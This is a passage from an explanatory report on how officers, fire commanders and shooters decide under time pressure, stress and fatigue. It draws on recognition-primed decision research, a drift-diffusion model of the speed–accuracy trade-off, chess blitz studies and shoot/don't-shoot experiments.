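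Peter Thunholm of the Swedish National Defence College tested planning of this kind with Swedish officers. According to the model's developers, divisional planning teams worked about 20 percent faster with it than with the formal process, and their plans tended to be bolder and better adapted to the situation. The time saved is modest for a method that drops all but one course of action, perhaps because most of the work lies in the details and the orders, or because staffs had never put much effort into the alternatives. The evidence on quality is harder to interpret, because a bold plan may be a bad one and only testing it against an opponent can show whether it is.

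According to Klein, the US Army's revised *Field Manual 101-5* kept the full comparison for when there was time, but added a shorter process for use once fighting had begun, a quick one for a commander with one or two staff officers, and a simple procedure for lieutenants. He counted this revision among the main achievements of naturalistic research. Some years later, Army planners still complained that the manual suggested shortening the process without properly explaining how. In 2003, the Army's manual on command, *FM 6-0*, also adopted parts of the naturalistic approach.

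The Marine Corps went further and built training around the idea. Its "Quick Decision" exercises used only paper and pencil, but put trainees under heavy time pressure with uncertain information to teach them to act without waiting for more. Klein's group also devised the "PreMortem", in which planners assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. The whole staff then imagines the plan going wrong, as a commander does in the RPD model. Army researchers had observed that helicopter crews rehearsing a mission mostly ran through the steps in order and seldom looked for ways the plan might break down, which is the part of mental simulation that is supposed to catch errors.

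### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his work on biases in judgment, spent several years with Klein trying to establish where they disagreed. They published the result in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that identifiable cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. If either condition is missing, an experienced person may be no more accurate than a beginner but feel just as confident as if both were met. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

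The conditions apply to tasks, not to professions, so the same officer may have trustworthy intuition about one part of the job and not about another. For the tasks that matter here, a rough assessment looks like this:

| Task | Are the cues regular? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a helicopter at an unfamiliar site | Yes | Yes, within seconds |
| Sizing up a house fire | Mostly | Usually, within minutes |
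| Identifying an unknown aircraft on radar | For routine traffic, yes; an attacker may imitate it | In a simulator, yes; at sea, seldom for real attacks |
| Predicting an enemy's next move | Only partly, since the enemy adapts and deceives | Late and hard to interpret |
| Choosing a plan for a brigade | Only partly | Late, and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have done |

Roth and colleagues describe a case that required two judgments, one better suited to intuition than the other. An air mission commander was flying soldiers to capture a man at a house. Three minutes out, he saw a wall around the house that was not in the pre-flight imagery. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, but the soldiers had no ladders, and the time they lost getting past it might let the man escape. The commander quickly judged where he could land safely, a skill pilots learn from thousands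 of landings. It was much harder to predict how the people inside the house would react, and past missions would have taught him less about that.

Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out skilled intuition. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples of activities that are uncertain but still regular enough for better moves to improve the odds. Deception is a harder problem, because an enemy who knows which cues officers rely on can fake them. When Raanan Lipshitz reviewed nine models of naturalistic decision making, including Klein's, for the 1993 book, he found that several dealt with missing, ambiguous or fast-changing information, but none explicitly dealt with deliberately misleading information.

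Military feedback is often poor even in training, where an army could control it. Klein observed exercises at the Army's staff college, its war college and two of its training bases, and found that schedules left little time for the review afterwards. Reviews concentrated on what the soldiers did and seldom explored why they misjudged the situation. Soldiers could therefore pick up and practise bad habits without finding out. Some exercises were so carelessly run that they taught the wrong thing. After twenty years of such training, an officer may have learned many patterns without being able to tell which are sound.

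Real attacks are also rare, so air-defence crews get plenty of practice at recognising airliners and patrols but almost none at recognising an attacker. When a crew lets a contact pass and nothing happens, it learns that the contact was harmless, but not how a real attacker would have looked. Simulators can supply the missing cases if the scenario writers know how an attacker would behave.

### Does more thought help?

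Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any activity can, so it is a fair test of whether an expert's first idea is good enough. In a 2012 experiment, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues used chess software to score the move each player first favoured and the one they finally chose. Further thought significantly improved the moves of both experts and weaker players, on easy and hard positions alike.

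The chess result counts against the view that experts need to deliberate only when a problem is unusual. It doesn't show that officers should take longer, because an approaching aircraft, unlike a chess position, keeps moving while they think. The experiment shows that even experts do worse when they act on their first idea, and an officer has to weigh that against the harm that delay could cause. When the situation is stable and time remains, the chess result supports using that time to deliberate.

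Direct observation of fire commanders supports the recognition account's claim about how often they decide by recognition, but raises a doubt about how good those decisions are. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, Philip Butler and Robert Honey (2015) analysed footage from helmet cameras that British incident commanders wore at real emergencies. National guidance expected commanders to assess the situation, form a plan and then carry it out, but the footage showed that they commonly went straight from assessing to acting, without an explicit plan. These findings depend much less on memory than Klein's do, because the cameras recorded the commanders at work.

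Some of the commanders may have mentally tested their actions before giving the order, since a camera can't record silent thought. Cohen-Hatton and Honey later trained commanders to ask themselves what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefit justified the risk. In virtual scenarios, on a training ground and at a live fire, these commanders were more likely to form explicit plans and think ahead than those with standard training. However, if commanders had already been doing all this silently, the questions should have made less difference to how much they thought ahead.

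Klein replied to this sort of criticism several times in his writings from the 1990s. He never claimed that recognition was the best strategy for everything, and he accepted that people may use both recognition and analysis within one task. He made stronger claims about errors, writing that experienced people don't show the biases that psychologists find in laboratories. He also argued that agonising over two nearly equal options is usually wasted effort, because it hardly matters which one a person picks.

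The Navy's own simulator tests contradict the first claim. In them, experienced teams held on to early assessments and interpreted new evidence in light of them. The second claim is sensible for a choice between two ladders, but it fails when the evidence is evenly balanced and the outcomes differ greatly. If an approaching aircraft is about as likely to be an airliner as an attacker, the decision is close, but getting it wrong may kill hundreds of people.

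A better reply from naturalistic researchers is to train officers to question their own reading of a situation. Marvin Cohen, who worked with Army and Navy officers, found that people often form a first explanation and then explain away the facts that don't fit. He taught officers to notice when they were explaining away too much. In his "Crystal Ball" exercise, commanders look for other explanations of the same evidence. This training still starts with recognition but adds a deliberate check, and by adding it the researchers concede that experience does not reliably provide one.

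### A divided committee

The dispute divided a US National Academies committee that studied how to improve the decisions of junior Marine leaders. *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (National Research Council, 2012) presents only the majority's view in its chapter on the science of decision making and includes a dissent in an appendix. The majority described the chapter as a selective review that drew on the knowledge of members with a particular interest in the subject.

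They largely sided with the naturalistic researchers. They thought training and aids built on formal models had neither improved decisions nor caught on in the field. The Marine Corps had adopted the RPD model, they said, because it closely matched what observers saw there. They wanted such descriptive research to remain the foundation for work on small-unit leaders. But they also wrote that no single theory could cover all the decisions these leaders make, and that the Marines' use of the RPD model was "worth reconsidering" because small-unit operations had changed.

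The majority's case is less independent than it looks, because the National Research Council report's section on naturalistic decision making came nearly word for word from a 2011 article by Christopher Nemeth and Gary Klein, as a footnote acknowledges. The section gives a range of 80 to 90 percent for how often people rely on recognition, based on interviews with fire commanders. It omits the 58 percent from Klein's second fire study and the 42 percent from the tank cadets, who were more like junior Marines than the fire commanders were. The majority also treated the match between the model and observed behaviour as evidence of scientific rigour. But the committee's task was to improve Marines' decisions, and a model can accurately describe how Marines decide without helping them decide better.

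On the evidence so far, the recognition account holds well for how experienced officers find an action once they have classified the situation. It is weakest on how they classify it, especially where an enemy may deceive them or feedback is rare. Klein (1997) warns in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* that systems that process data before officers see it, or leave them waiting passively for it, can keep them from using their expertise.

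The account therefore predicts that an AI aid will help experienced officers more by showing them evidence against their current reading of a situation than by proposing an action. It also predicts that a system that learns from past cases will be least reliable in the same situations as human intuition, because both need regular cues and clear feedback.

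## What a shorter deadline does to accuracy

People who decide sooner on the same evidence usually make more mistakes, an effect psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The loss of accuracy varies widely, and some experts seem to lose none. A simple mathematical model helps to explain why, because it separates how good a person's evidence is from how much of it they wait for.

### How hurrying causes errors

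In an evidence-accumulation model, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. The best-known, the drift-diffusion model, covers choices between two answers, such as "hostile" and "harmless". The total starts at zero, and each new piece of evidence moves it up or down, on average towards the right answer but with a lot of random variation. The person gives one answer if the total reaches an upper threshold and the other if it reaches a lower one. Errors happen when a run of misleading evidence takes the total to the wrong threshold first.

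The model needs three numbers. Evidence quality, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. Noise, s, is the size of the random variation. The threshold, a, is the distance from zero to either boundary, and it represents how much evidence the person wants before deciding. Then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where exp is the exponential function and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The decision time leaves out the moments a person needs to see the target and move a finger.

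The table sets the noise at 1. The numbers are illustrative, with time in arbitrary units, and don't come from measurements of real officers.

| Situation | Evidence quality (v) | Threshold (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Hurried, better evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Unhurried, better evidence | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
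| Unhurried, worse evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Extra cautious | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

People hurry by lowering their threshold (a), the amount of evidence they require before deciding. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts decision time by about 70 percent but raises the error rate from 12 to 27 percent. If the quality of the evidence (v) then doubles, accuracy returns to 88 percent, because accuracy depends on v multiplied by a. The decision is now four times as fast as the unhurried one, because the person collects half as much evidence at twice the speed.

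Extra caution has diminishing returns. Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by ten percentage points but makes the decision take two and a half times as long. Whether the gain is worth the delay depends on what could happen in the meantime. In a gunfight, the other side may shoot first. For this reason, *Small arms combat modeling* proposes scoring shooters in simulated engagements that measure speed and accuracy together.

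The hurried person and the person with worse evidence are both right 73 percent of the time, but the second takes four times as long to decide. Anyone who looks only at error rates could confuse the two. More time would help the hurried person, while the other mainly needs better evidence.

Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023), in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, fitted the drift-diffusion model to threat judgments made with and without pressure to be fast. Under pressure, participants lowered their thresholds, meaning they decided on less evidence. They also spent less time on parts of the response other than the decision, such as the movement itself. The rate at which they processed information did not change.

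In a second experiment, participants judged threats confidently after seeing a picture for only 30 milliseconds, and longer exposures made little difference to their ratings. A glance may have been enough for those pictures, but if people are this confident after one, they may not notice when they have looked too briefly.

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel were slower and less accurate at telling friends from foes when the images were less clear, as the model implies. They also became more willing to shoot, so they identified more of the enemies but fired on more friends.

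In the model, evidence arrives at a steady rate, but in the field it often doesn't. The officer at the plastics factory had to wait 30 to 60 seconds to see whether the smoke would turn white. A ten-second deadline would have forced him to decide without that evidence. When the decisive cue comes late, a slightly earlier deadline may greatly reduce accuracy, and skill can't make up for it.

### Dropping information and changing strategy

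When people choose between options that differ in several ways, they can also save time by skipping information or changing how they compare the options. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1988) asked people to choose between gambles on a computer screen that showed each probability and payoff only when the person pointed at it, so the computer could record what people looked at, in what order and for how long. With 25 seconds to choose, people mostly worked faster and skipped a little of the information. With 15 seconds, they worked faster still, skipped more of the information, and switched from evaluating each gamble as a whole to comparing the gambles on one feature at a time.

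Changing strategy under a deadline can be sensible. Payne and colleagues found in computer simulations that several simple rules led to better choices than fully weighing the options when time ran out before the weighing was finished.

The apartment fire shows how this can happen. At ten seconds a judgment, the full scoring table takes two minutes. If the commander scores the options in order and has to stop after 30 seconds, he has at most finished scoring fighting the fire and has not started on the other two options. A simpler rule is to take the option that scores best on the most important criterion. If that criterion is the occupants' lives, he needs only three scores, and he picks the search, which is also the best option in the full table.

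The shortcut works because one criterion outweighs the others. With almost equal weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, fighting the fire would score 5.7 in the full table and the search 5.4, but the shortcut would still pick the search. The fire commanders who compared options on a single consideration were using much the same shortcut, and it would have worked well whenever that consideration mattered most.

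Klein and colleagues cite two experiments by Howell in which time pressure made people worse at applying their own decision rules. Klein also reports that in some studies people who worked unsystematically did better than people trained and told to use the classical procedure. A staff that has practised only the full method may therefore be badly prepared when there isn't time to complete it.

### Chess on a fast clock

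If experts decide mainly by recognition, a shorter deadline should reduce their accuracy only a little, because it mostly takes away time for analysis. Chess is a good test of this because tournaments run at different speeds and a computer can score every move. Under the traditional rules, players had two and a half hours for their first 40 moves, or nearly four minutes a move. In blitz chess, they have five minutes for the whole game, or seven and a half seconds a move over 40 moves.

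Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall (1988) compared three chess masters with three much weaker players in blitz and standard games. According to Vidulich and Tsang's *Expert Performance and Time Pressure* (2016), a grandmaster rated the moves on a five-point scale without knowing who had played them or how fast. The masters' moves received higher ratings, but the ratings showed no difference between blitz and standard games.

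With three players in each group and eight games per player, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, so its support for recognition is weaker than it looks. The ratings may also have been too coarse. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet relays an objection from Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst that the ratings failed to separate the masters from the weaker players in standard games. If so, the masters' overall advantage came largely from blitz, which would suggest that the fast clock hurt the weaker players more.

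Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to count blunders by top grandmasters, defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in classical games, at about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at under 30 seconds a move. Chabris and Hearst called the increase substantial. Gobet replied that a rise of about 36 percent was small for a sixfold cut in thinking time. He thought it supported the view that grandmasters rely mainly on recognition, because players who depended on calculation should have blundered more. But he also pointed out that the computer caught only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose through small ones. This weakens his argument, since the faster games may have contained many more small errors.

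Vidulich and Tsang analysed 13 grandmasters who had played both standard and blitz games in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1999, including the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and five others from the top ten. They measured how far each move fell short of the computer's best choice, so small errors counted too. The average shortfall was 0.18 in standard games and 0.41 in blitz, and all 13 players did worse in blitz. Some may have tried less hard in the blitz event, but that is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent effect.

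So even the best experts lose accuracy when they have only seconds. It is less clear whether greater skill reduces the loss. In Vidulich and Tsang's data, the average shortfall rose by 0.15 for the six top-ten players and by 0.30 for the other seven, so by this measure skill roughly halved the loss. But some of the best players had large proportional increases in error. Vladimir Kramnik, who had the smallest errors of all in the standard games, made errors three and a half times as large in blitz.

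The model produces the same ambiguity. Suppose an expert has an evidence quality of 2, a novice has 1, and both halve their thresholds. The expert's accuracy falls from 98 to 88 percent and the novice's from 88 to 73, so the expert loses fewer points. But the expert's error rate rises more than sixfold, while the novice's slightly more than doubles. An organisation that relies on experts because they almost never make mistakes should care about the sixfold increase.

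Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. This finding and Vidulich and Tsang's could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Time pressure may worsen a strong player's moves less than a weak player's and still make the strong player win less reliably, because chance decides more games when both sides blunder more.

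Two other findings are often cited in favour of recognition. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004), blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' overall ratings. The best slow players therefore tend to be the best fast players too, but this could be true even if everyone played worse in blitz. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that Kasparov was only slightly weaker when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. However, van Harreveld and colleagues note that his drop of about 100 rating points would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth.

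Time pressure may reduce accuracy mainly at very short deadlines. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study of chess errors in which time pressure had almost no effect until players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered far more. Having one more blunder among five possible moves affected the error rate about as much as a 600-point difference in player rating, roughly the gap between a candidate master and the best players in history.

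This fits the other results, since blitz players average less than ten seconds a move and rapid players usually have more. The ten-second figure is specific to chess and shouldn't be applied to radar consoles. But the results suggest that a few more seconds can help a great deal when someone has almost no time, and hardly at all when they already have a minute.

### Shooting at the wrong person

Decisions to shoot often take about a second, and the serious error is firing at a friend or a bystander. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) gave 13 students infrared guns and had them watch a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, a masked and armed research assistant stepped into view for a second and a half. A backwards cap meant an enemy, and a forwards cap meant a friend. Each student did 180 trials with 89 percent enemies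 and 180 with 11 percent.

| | Mostly enemies | Mostly friends |
|---|---|---|
| Share of friends shot | 32.7% | 1.2% |
| Average time to fire at an enemy | 1,111 ms | 1,248 ms |
| Share of enemies missed by not firing | 0.6% | 1.2% |

When enemies were common, the students fired about a seventh of a second sooner and shot almost a third of the friends. Those trials included only about 20 friends, so each student shot six or seven on average, compared with about two of the 160 friends in the other condition. Students who fired faster also tended to shoot more friends.

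The time saved can't account for all of the extra errors. After a long run of enemies, students expected another before they looked, and they had got into a rhythm of firing. Wilson and colleagues blame the rhythm, arguing that students often recognised a friend too late to stop the shot. In an earlier experiment, seven students searched rooms with the same kind of gun. They shot 3.6 percent of friends when enemies were rare, 4.8 percent when half the people were enemies, and 23.5 percent when most were. The rate rose steeply only when most people were enemies, which fits a habit that takes hold once firing becomes the normal response. But a sample of seven is weak evidence for where the danger begins.

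These were students with little or no experience of firearms. Better evidence on trained shooters suggests that stopping is an ability separate from speed. Biggs and Pettijohn, in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, used existing military training scenarios and realistic weapons. *Shooting the Wrong Person*, an article on the research, reports that people who were better at stopping a response they had already started shot fewer people they shouldn't have, after allowing for marksmanship. Faster responders landed more lethal hits on real threats. Both links were modest. An instructor who rewards only fast hits might therefore neglect the ability to stop.

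Skilled shooters can also be both faster and more accurate than others. *Not according to plan* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal of the usual trade-off among experts in live fire at a national shooting competition. The experts also hit fewer "no-shoot" targets than less skilled shooters. The model can explain this through differences in evidence quality. With the same threshold, someone with an evidence quality of 2 is right 98 percent of the time and takes 0.48 units of time to decide, while someone with an evidence quality of 1 is right 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76. Because comparisons between people mostly reflect skill, researchers have to test the same person at two speeds to measure how hurrying affects accuracy, as the blitz studies did.

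Part of that skill is knowing where to look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to looking at relevant cues, especially the suspect's hand. In one study, when elite officers correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of their gaze on the object in the hand rose from 18 to 71 percent. Looking there gives officers better evidence in the same amount of time, so they can decide sooner without losing accuracy, but it doesn't help while the hand is still in a pocket.

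The shooters in the live-fire study hit more no-shoot targets when they had more opportunity to plan, and a second experiment confirmed this. This may be because shooters who had rehearsed a sequence carried it out without checking each target. Extra time improves accuracy if people use it to gather evidence about the target, but it can reduce accuracy if they use it to commit to a response.

### Taking too long

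Some officers have the opposite problem and decide too late. The psychologists Laurence Alison and Neil Shortland, who study emergency commanders and soldiers, call this decision inertia. The officer keeps deliberating although more thought or information is unlikely to help, typically because every option looks bad. For example, a commander may have to choose between sending a crew into a building that may collapse and leaving people inside it, and waiting can feel safer than either.

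Someone who decides as the recognition-primed decision model describes could get stuck here, rejecting one flawed action after another, because the model has no step for accepting the least bad option. The chiefs at the pumping-station fire had a similar difficulty, although they also lacked the specialists' knowledge.

In 2015, Alison, Nicola Power and colleagues reported on a two-day exercise in which 194 people from fourteen agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military, responded to a simulated disaster. When a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a common goal, the agencies talked to each other less, spent time looking for information they didn't need, and stalled on the decision. These findings are inferred largely from the messages people sent, so they are better evidence of how organisations behave than of how individual commanders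 think. Still, they suggest that a deadline can sometimes improve a decision by forcing someone to make it.

The drift-diffusion model offers a rough analogy. If the evidence quality is only 0.1, a person with a threshold of 2 takes about sixteen times as long as one with a threshold of 0.5, and is right 60 percent of the time instead of 52. For most decisions in an emergency, that gain in accuracy would be far too small to justify the delay. Decision inertia is often worse than the analogy implies, because the commander may already know the facts. Another report on the state of the building won't help the commander decide how much risk to the crew is acceptable.

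Delay is sometimes deliberate. The cruiser captain who let two Iranian fighters keep circling was waiting for particular evidence and had decided how close they could come before he would engage. An officer who can't say what new information would change the decision probably has no good reason to delay it.

The trade-off therefore predicts that an AI aid will make people both faster and more accurate if it improves the evidence they get each second, but less accurate if it only leads them to decide sooner, with the largest loss when they have only seconds. It also predicts that faster information will do little for officers who are stuck because all their options are bad.

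## What fear, fatigue and overload add to a short deadline

A short deadline limits how much evidence a person can gather, and stress changes how they use it. Fear, exhaustion and overload lead to different mistakes. Frightened people tend to act against dangers that aren't there, and exhausted people are more likely to miss real ones. Overload mostly impairs tasks that a person hasn't practised until they are automatic.

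### Threat

Much of the evidence on threat comes from two Dutch researchers, Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans, who had police officers make shooting decisions while a machine fired plastic pellets at their legs. For *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), they and Geert Savelsbergh tested 36 officers with an average of 15 years' service. Each officer stood with a blank-firing pistol in front of a life-size video in which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. In 48 trials the machine, called a "shoot-back cannon", was on, and it hit each officer five to seven times. In another 48 trials the officers knew it was off.

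With the cannon on, officers shot 18.3 percent of the surrendering suspects, compared with 11.8 percent when it was off. They also fired slightly sooner at armed suspects (after 467 milliseconds instead of 493), and their shooting accuracy fell from 84 to 78 percent.

Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, and fear hardly changed where they looked. This may be because the suspects appeared so suddenly that the officers had little time to choose where to look. But *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment, reports that many officers said the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot when the cannon was on. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected and less on what they saw.

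The drift-diffusion model can represent such an expectation as a head start. The evidence total starts somewhat nearer to the "shoot" threshold instead of at zero, halfway between the two thresholds. The illustrative table below compares this with ordinary hurrying, using numbers that raise wrongful shootings from 12 to 18 percent in both cases, with evidence quality and noise both set to 1.

| Condition | Unarmed people shot | Armed people not shot | Mean decision time, person armed |
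|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (threshold 1) | 12% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Hurried (threshold 0.75) | 18% | 18% | 0.48 |
| Expecting a threat (threshold 1, start 0.19 nearer to "shoot") | 18% | 8% | 0.66 |

The officers' behavior was closer to the pattern in the last row. They shot more people they should not have shot, but they still responded to most real threats and were only a little faster. More time would help someone who is rushed, but someone who expects a threat may instead need a reason to doubt that it is there.

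Wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, whether the cannon was on or off. Officers had probably started to fire before they could tell whether there was a gun, and the threat made an existing habit more common. (The simple model doesn't reproduce this gap. It would need a head start that varies from one trial to the next.)

The same group repeated the experiment in 2015 with 57 officers, and wrongful shootings rose from 9.7 to 16.5 percent under threat (*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*). The effect is therefore repeatable, at least in one laboratory with one kind of threat. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* found a similar result with a different threat, a suspect who approached with either a plastic knife or an electrical one. Officers shot earlier at the suspect with the electrical knife, but their estimates of the distance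 didn't change. When they only had to say when they would fire, they didn't choose an earlier moment for the electrical knife. Threat seems to have affected their readiness to act more than their perception of distance.

In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, police recruits felt more anxious in a high-stress scenario than in a low-stress one but shot no less accurately. However, they shot poorly in both, and their bodies reacted about equally to both, so the "low-stress" scenario may have been stressful enough to hide any difference in accuracy.

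Threat also affects the parts of a job that depend on working memory, which holds the few facts a person is using at the moment. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on their checklist, but they communicated less well and later remembered less about the case. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that more anxious officers communicated worse and used force less proportionately during arrests.

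How much threat harms performance may depend on whether people think they can cope. According to Hou and colleagues, people who think they can may become more attentive and move better, while those who think they can't tend to lose working memory and organise the task badly.

### Sleep loss and hardship

Navy SEAL candidates go through a "Hell Week" of almost continuous exertion and cold, with almost no sleep. *Effects of caffeine, sleep loss, and stress on cognitive performance and mood* (Lieberman, Tharion and Shukitt-Hale, 2002) reports tests of 68 candidates after 72 hours without sleep. Their vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals, had fallen by 37 percent, and their mood and working memory had also worsened.

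Each trainee took a capsule containing 100, 200 or 300 milligrams of caffeine, or none. The two larger doses improved vigilance, reaction time and learning, and some of the benefit lasted eight hours. Caffeine made no difference to marksmanship. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) tested repeated 200-milligram doses on 20 Special Forces personnel, who worked through three nights with only four hours' sleep each afternoon. Caffeine improved both their reasoning and their alertness. Some of the impairment therefore comes from ordinary sleepiness, which an army can treat more easily than fear.

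Experience doesn't seem to prevent mental performance from declining under combat-like stress. In *The fog of war* (2005), Lieberman's group gave the same computer tests to SEAL trainees and to Army Ranger officers with an average of nine years' service, during each group's combat-like training. Both groups got much worse at everything from simple reactions to logical reasoning. The researchers say the losses exceeded those that alcohol intoxication typically causes.

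These studies can't show how much of the loss came from lack of sleep, because the men were also cold, exhausted or underfed. That mixture is realistic enough to help predict how soldiers will perform in the field, but it isn't much help in deciding whether to give them a nap, a meal or a warm room. The tests also measured reactions, memory and reasoning separately, so they don't show how often a tired commander would choose the wrong action.

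A tired person may also perform normally at first. In *Information Processing Changes Following Extended Stress*, people returning from a stressful field exercise performed at about their normal level at the start of a test session but declined during it, even though no task lasted longer than a minute. So an exhausted officer might handle one urgent decision normally and fail at the next few. A quick test of alertness at the start of a watch could easily miss this.

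### Overload

Overload reduces the time available for each decision. An operator who has one minute to judge a single aircraft has, on average, less than ten seconds for each of six, because switching between them and remembering where each judgment stood also takes time.

Practice protects some tasks from overload more than others. Gonzalez (2008) builds on experiments from the 1970s by the psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin. When a signal always requires the same response, practice makes detecting it automatic, and extra work no longer interferes. Detection still takes attention if the same item is sometimes a target and sometimes a distraction, and people have to check items one by one.

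An air-defence operator does both kinds of work. A missile-warning tone always means the same thing, but the same track number can refer to different aircraft on different days. Morrison and colleagues describe Navy teams that mixed up similar track numbers in crowded traffic, which is the sort of error this theory predicts. More experience at sea would probably not have prevented these errors, because the teams had no lasting link between number and aircraft to learn.

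A tool meant to reduce overload can backfire because someone has to read it. Hodgetts (2015), who studied interruptions in a simulated naval air-warfare task, points out that a display feature can reduce errors in one part of a job while causing more in another.

### Is hurried scanning a defect?

Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued in their 1977 book *Decision Making* that people who face a serious threat and believe they have too little time to escape it often become "hypervigilant". They search frantically, jump between options, and seize on whatever seems to offer quick relief. Janis and Mann regarded this as a defect and recommended "vigilance", a careful search through all the options before choosing.

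In a 1987 experiment, Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and led some of them to expect electric shocks. He set no time limit, but the students expecting shocks more often answered before they had looked at every choice, and they went through the choices in a less orderly way. Students who scanned like this also tended to get fewer answers right.

In 1997, Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found the opposite in a simulated naval task, in which people identified contacts on a radar screen under time pressure. Participants trained to scan the information selectively, in no fixed order, performed better than those trained to go through it systematically. Johnston and colleagues concluded that what Janis and Mann called a defect could be a sensible adaptation to this kind of work.

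Both results make sense given the time available. As with the scoring table for the apartment fire, a person who works through everything in order can run out of time before reaching the most important item. An operator who has time to read only five of ten items has an even chance of missing the most telling one, unless the operator knows from experience which to read first. Keinan's students gained nothing by skipping choices because they had time for all of them and no way of knowing which were safe to skip.

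Janis and Mann were also describing a different behaviour, something close to panic, whereas Johnston and colleagues taught people a way of scanning and asked them to use it. The Johnston experiment is good evidence that a selective search can beat a complete one when time is short. It only weakly supports the idea that frightened people search selectively in a useful way, since fear may make them look at whatever is most alarming.

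Eye movements suggest that officers vary a lot in how they respond to stress. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* describes a 2024 exercise in which 44 police officers faced an armed attacker and their heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute. Officers in one group made about 48 rapid eye movements each and looked longer at possible threats, while those in the other made about 100. Heart rates rose by similar amounts in both groups, but 85.5 percent of the first group returned fire, compared with 50 percent of the second. More of the first group had tactical training (72 percent against 53), although the two groups had served for similar lengths of time. The training may have taught them to scan well, or good scanners may have been more likely to get it. Because returning fire was the right response, the exercise can't show which group would have been better at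 sparing an unarmed person.

### How much worse is combat?

Ethics rules prevent researchers from frightening volunteers as badly as an enemy would. *Identification Performance During Quarantine by COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this point about experiments on crime witnesses, and Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues accept that their cannon causes only modest anxiety compared with a real gunfight. Military survival schools are a partial exception, because they already put students through harsh treatment that researchers can study without inflicting it.

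At the US Navy's survival school, students spend about three days in a mock prison camp. Instructors interrogate each student alone for half an hour, and may slap them, punch them in the stomach or slam them into a wall. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) reports that the students' stress hormones rise higher than those of pilots landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time.

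Charles Morgan's group asked 509 Navy and Marine personnel to identify their captors a day after high-stress or low-stress sessions. The results appear in the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025).

| How they saw the suspects | Correct after high stress | Correct after low stress |
|---|---|---|
| Live line-up | 30% | 62% |
| Photographs shown one at a time | 49% | 76% |

High stress lowered identification accuracy by 32 percentage points in the live line-up and by 27 with photographs. People who were certain were no more likely to be right than people who had doubts.

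The 2013 study of 861 personnel tested whether researchers could alter such memories. An hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed some students a photograph of a different man and asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. In some conditions, more than half of the students who had seen a misleading photograph later picked the wrong man, although the rules had forced them to look their real interrogator in the face. The results show that intense stress doesn't protect a memory from tampering, but they can't show that stress made the tampering easier, because all the students had gone through the same harsh interrogation.

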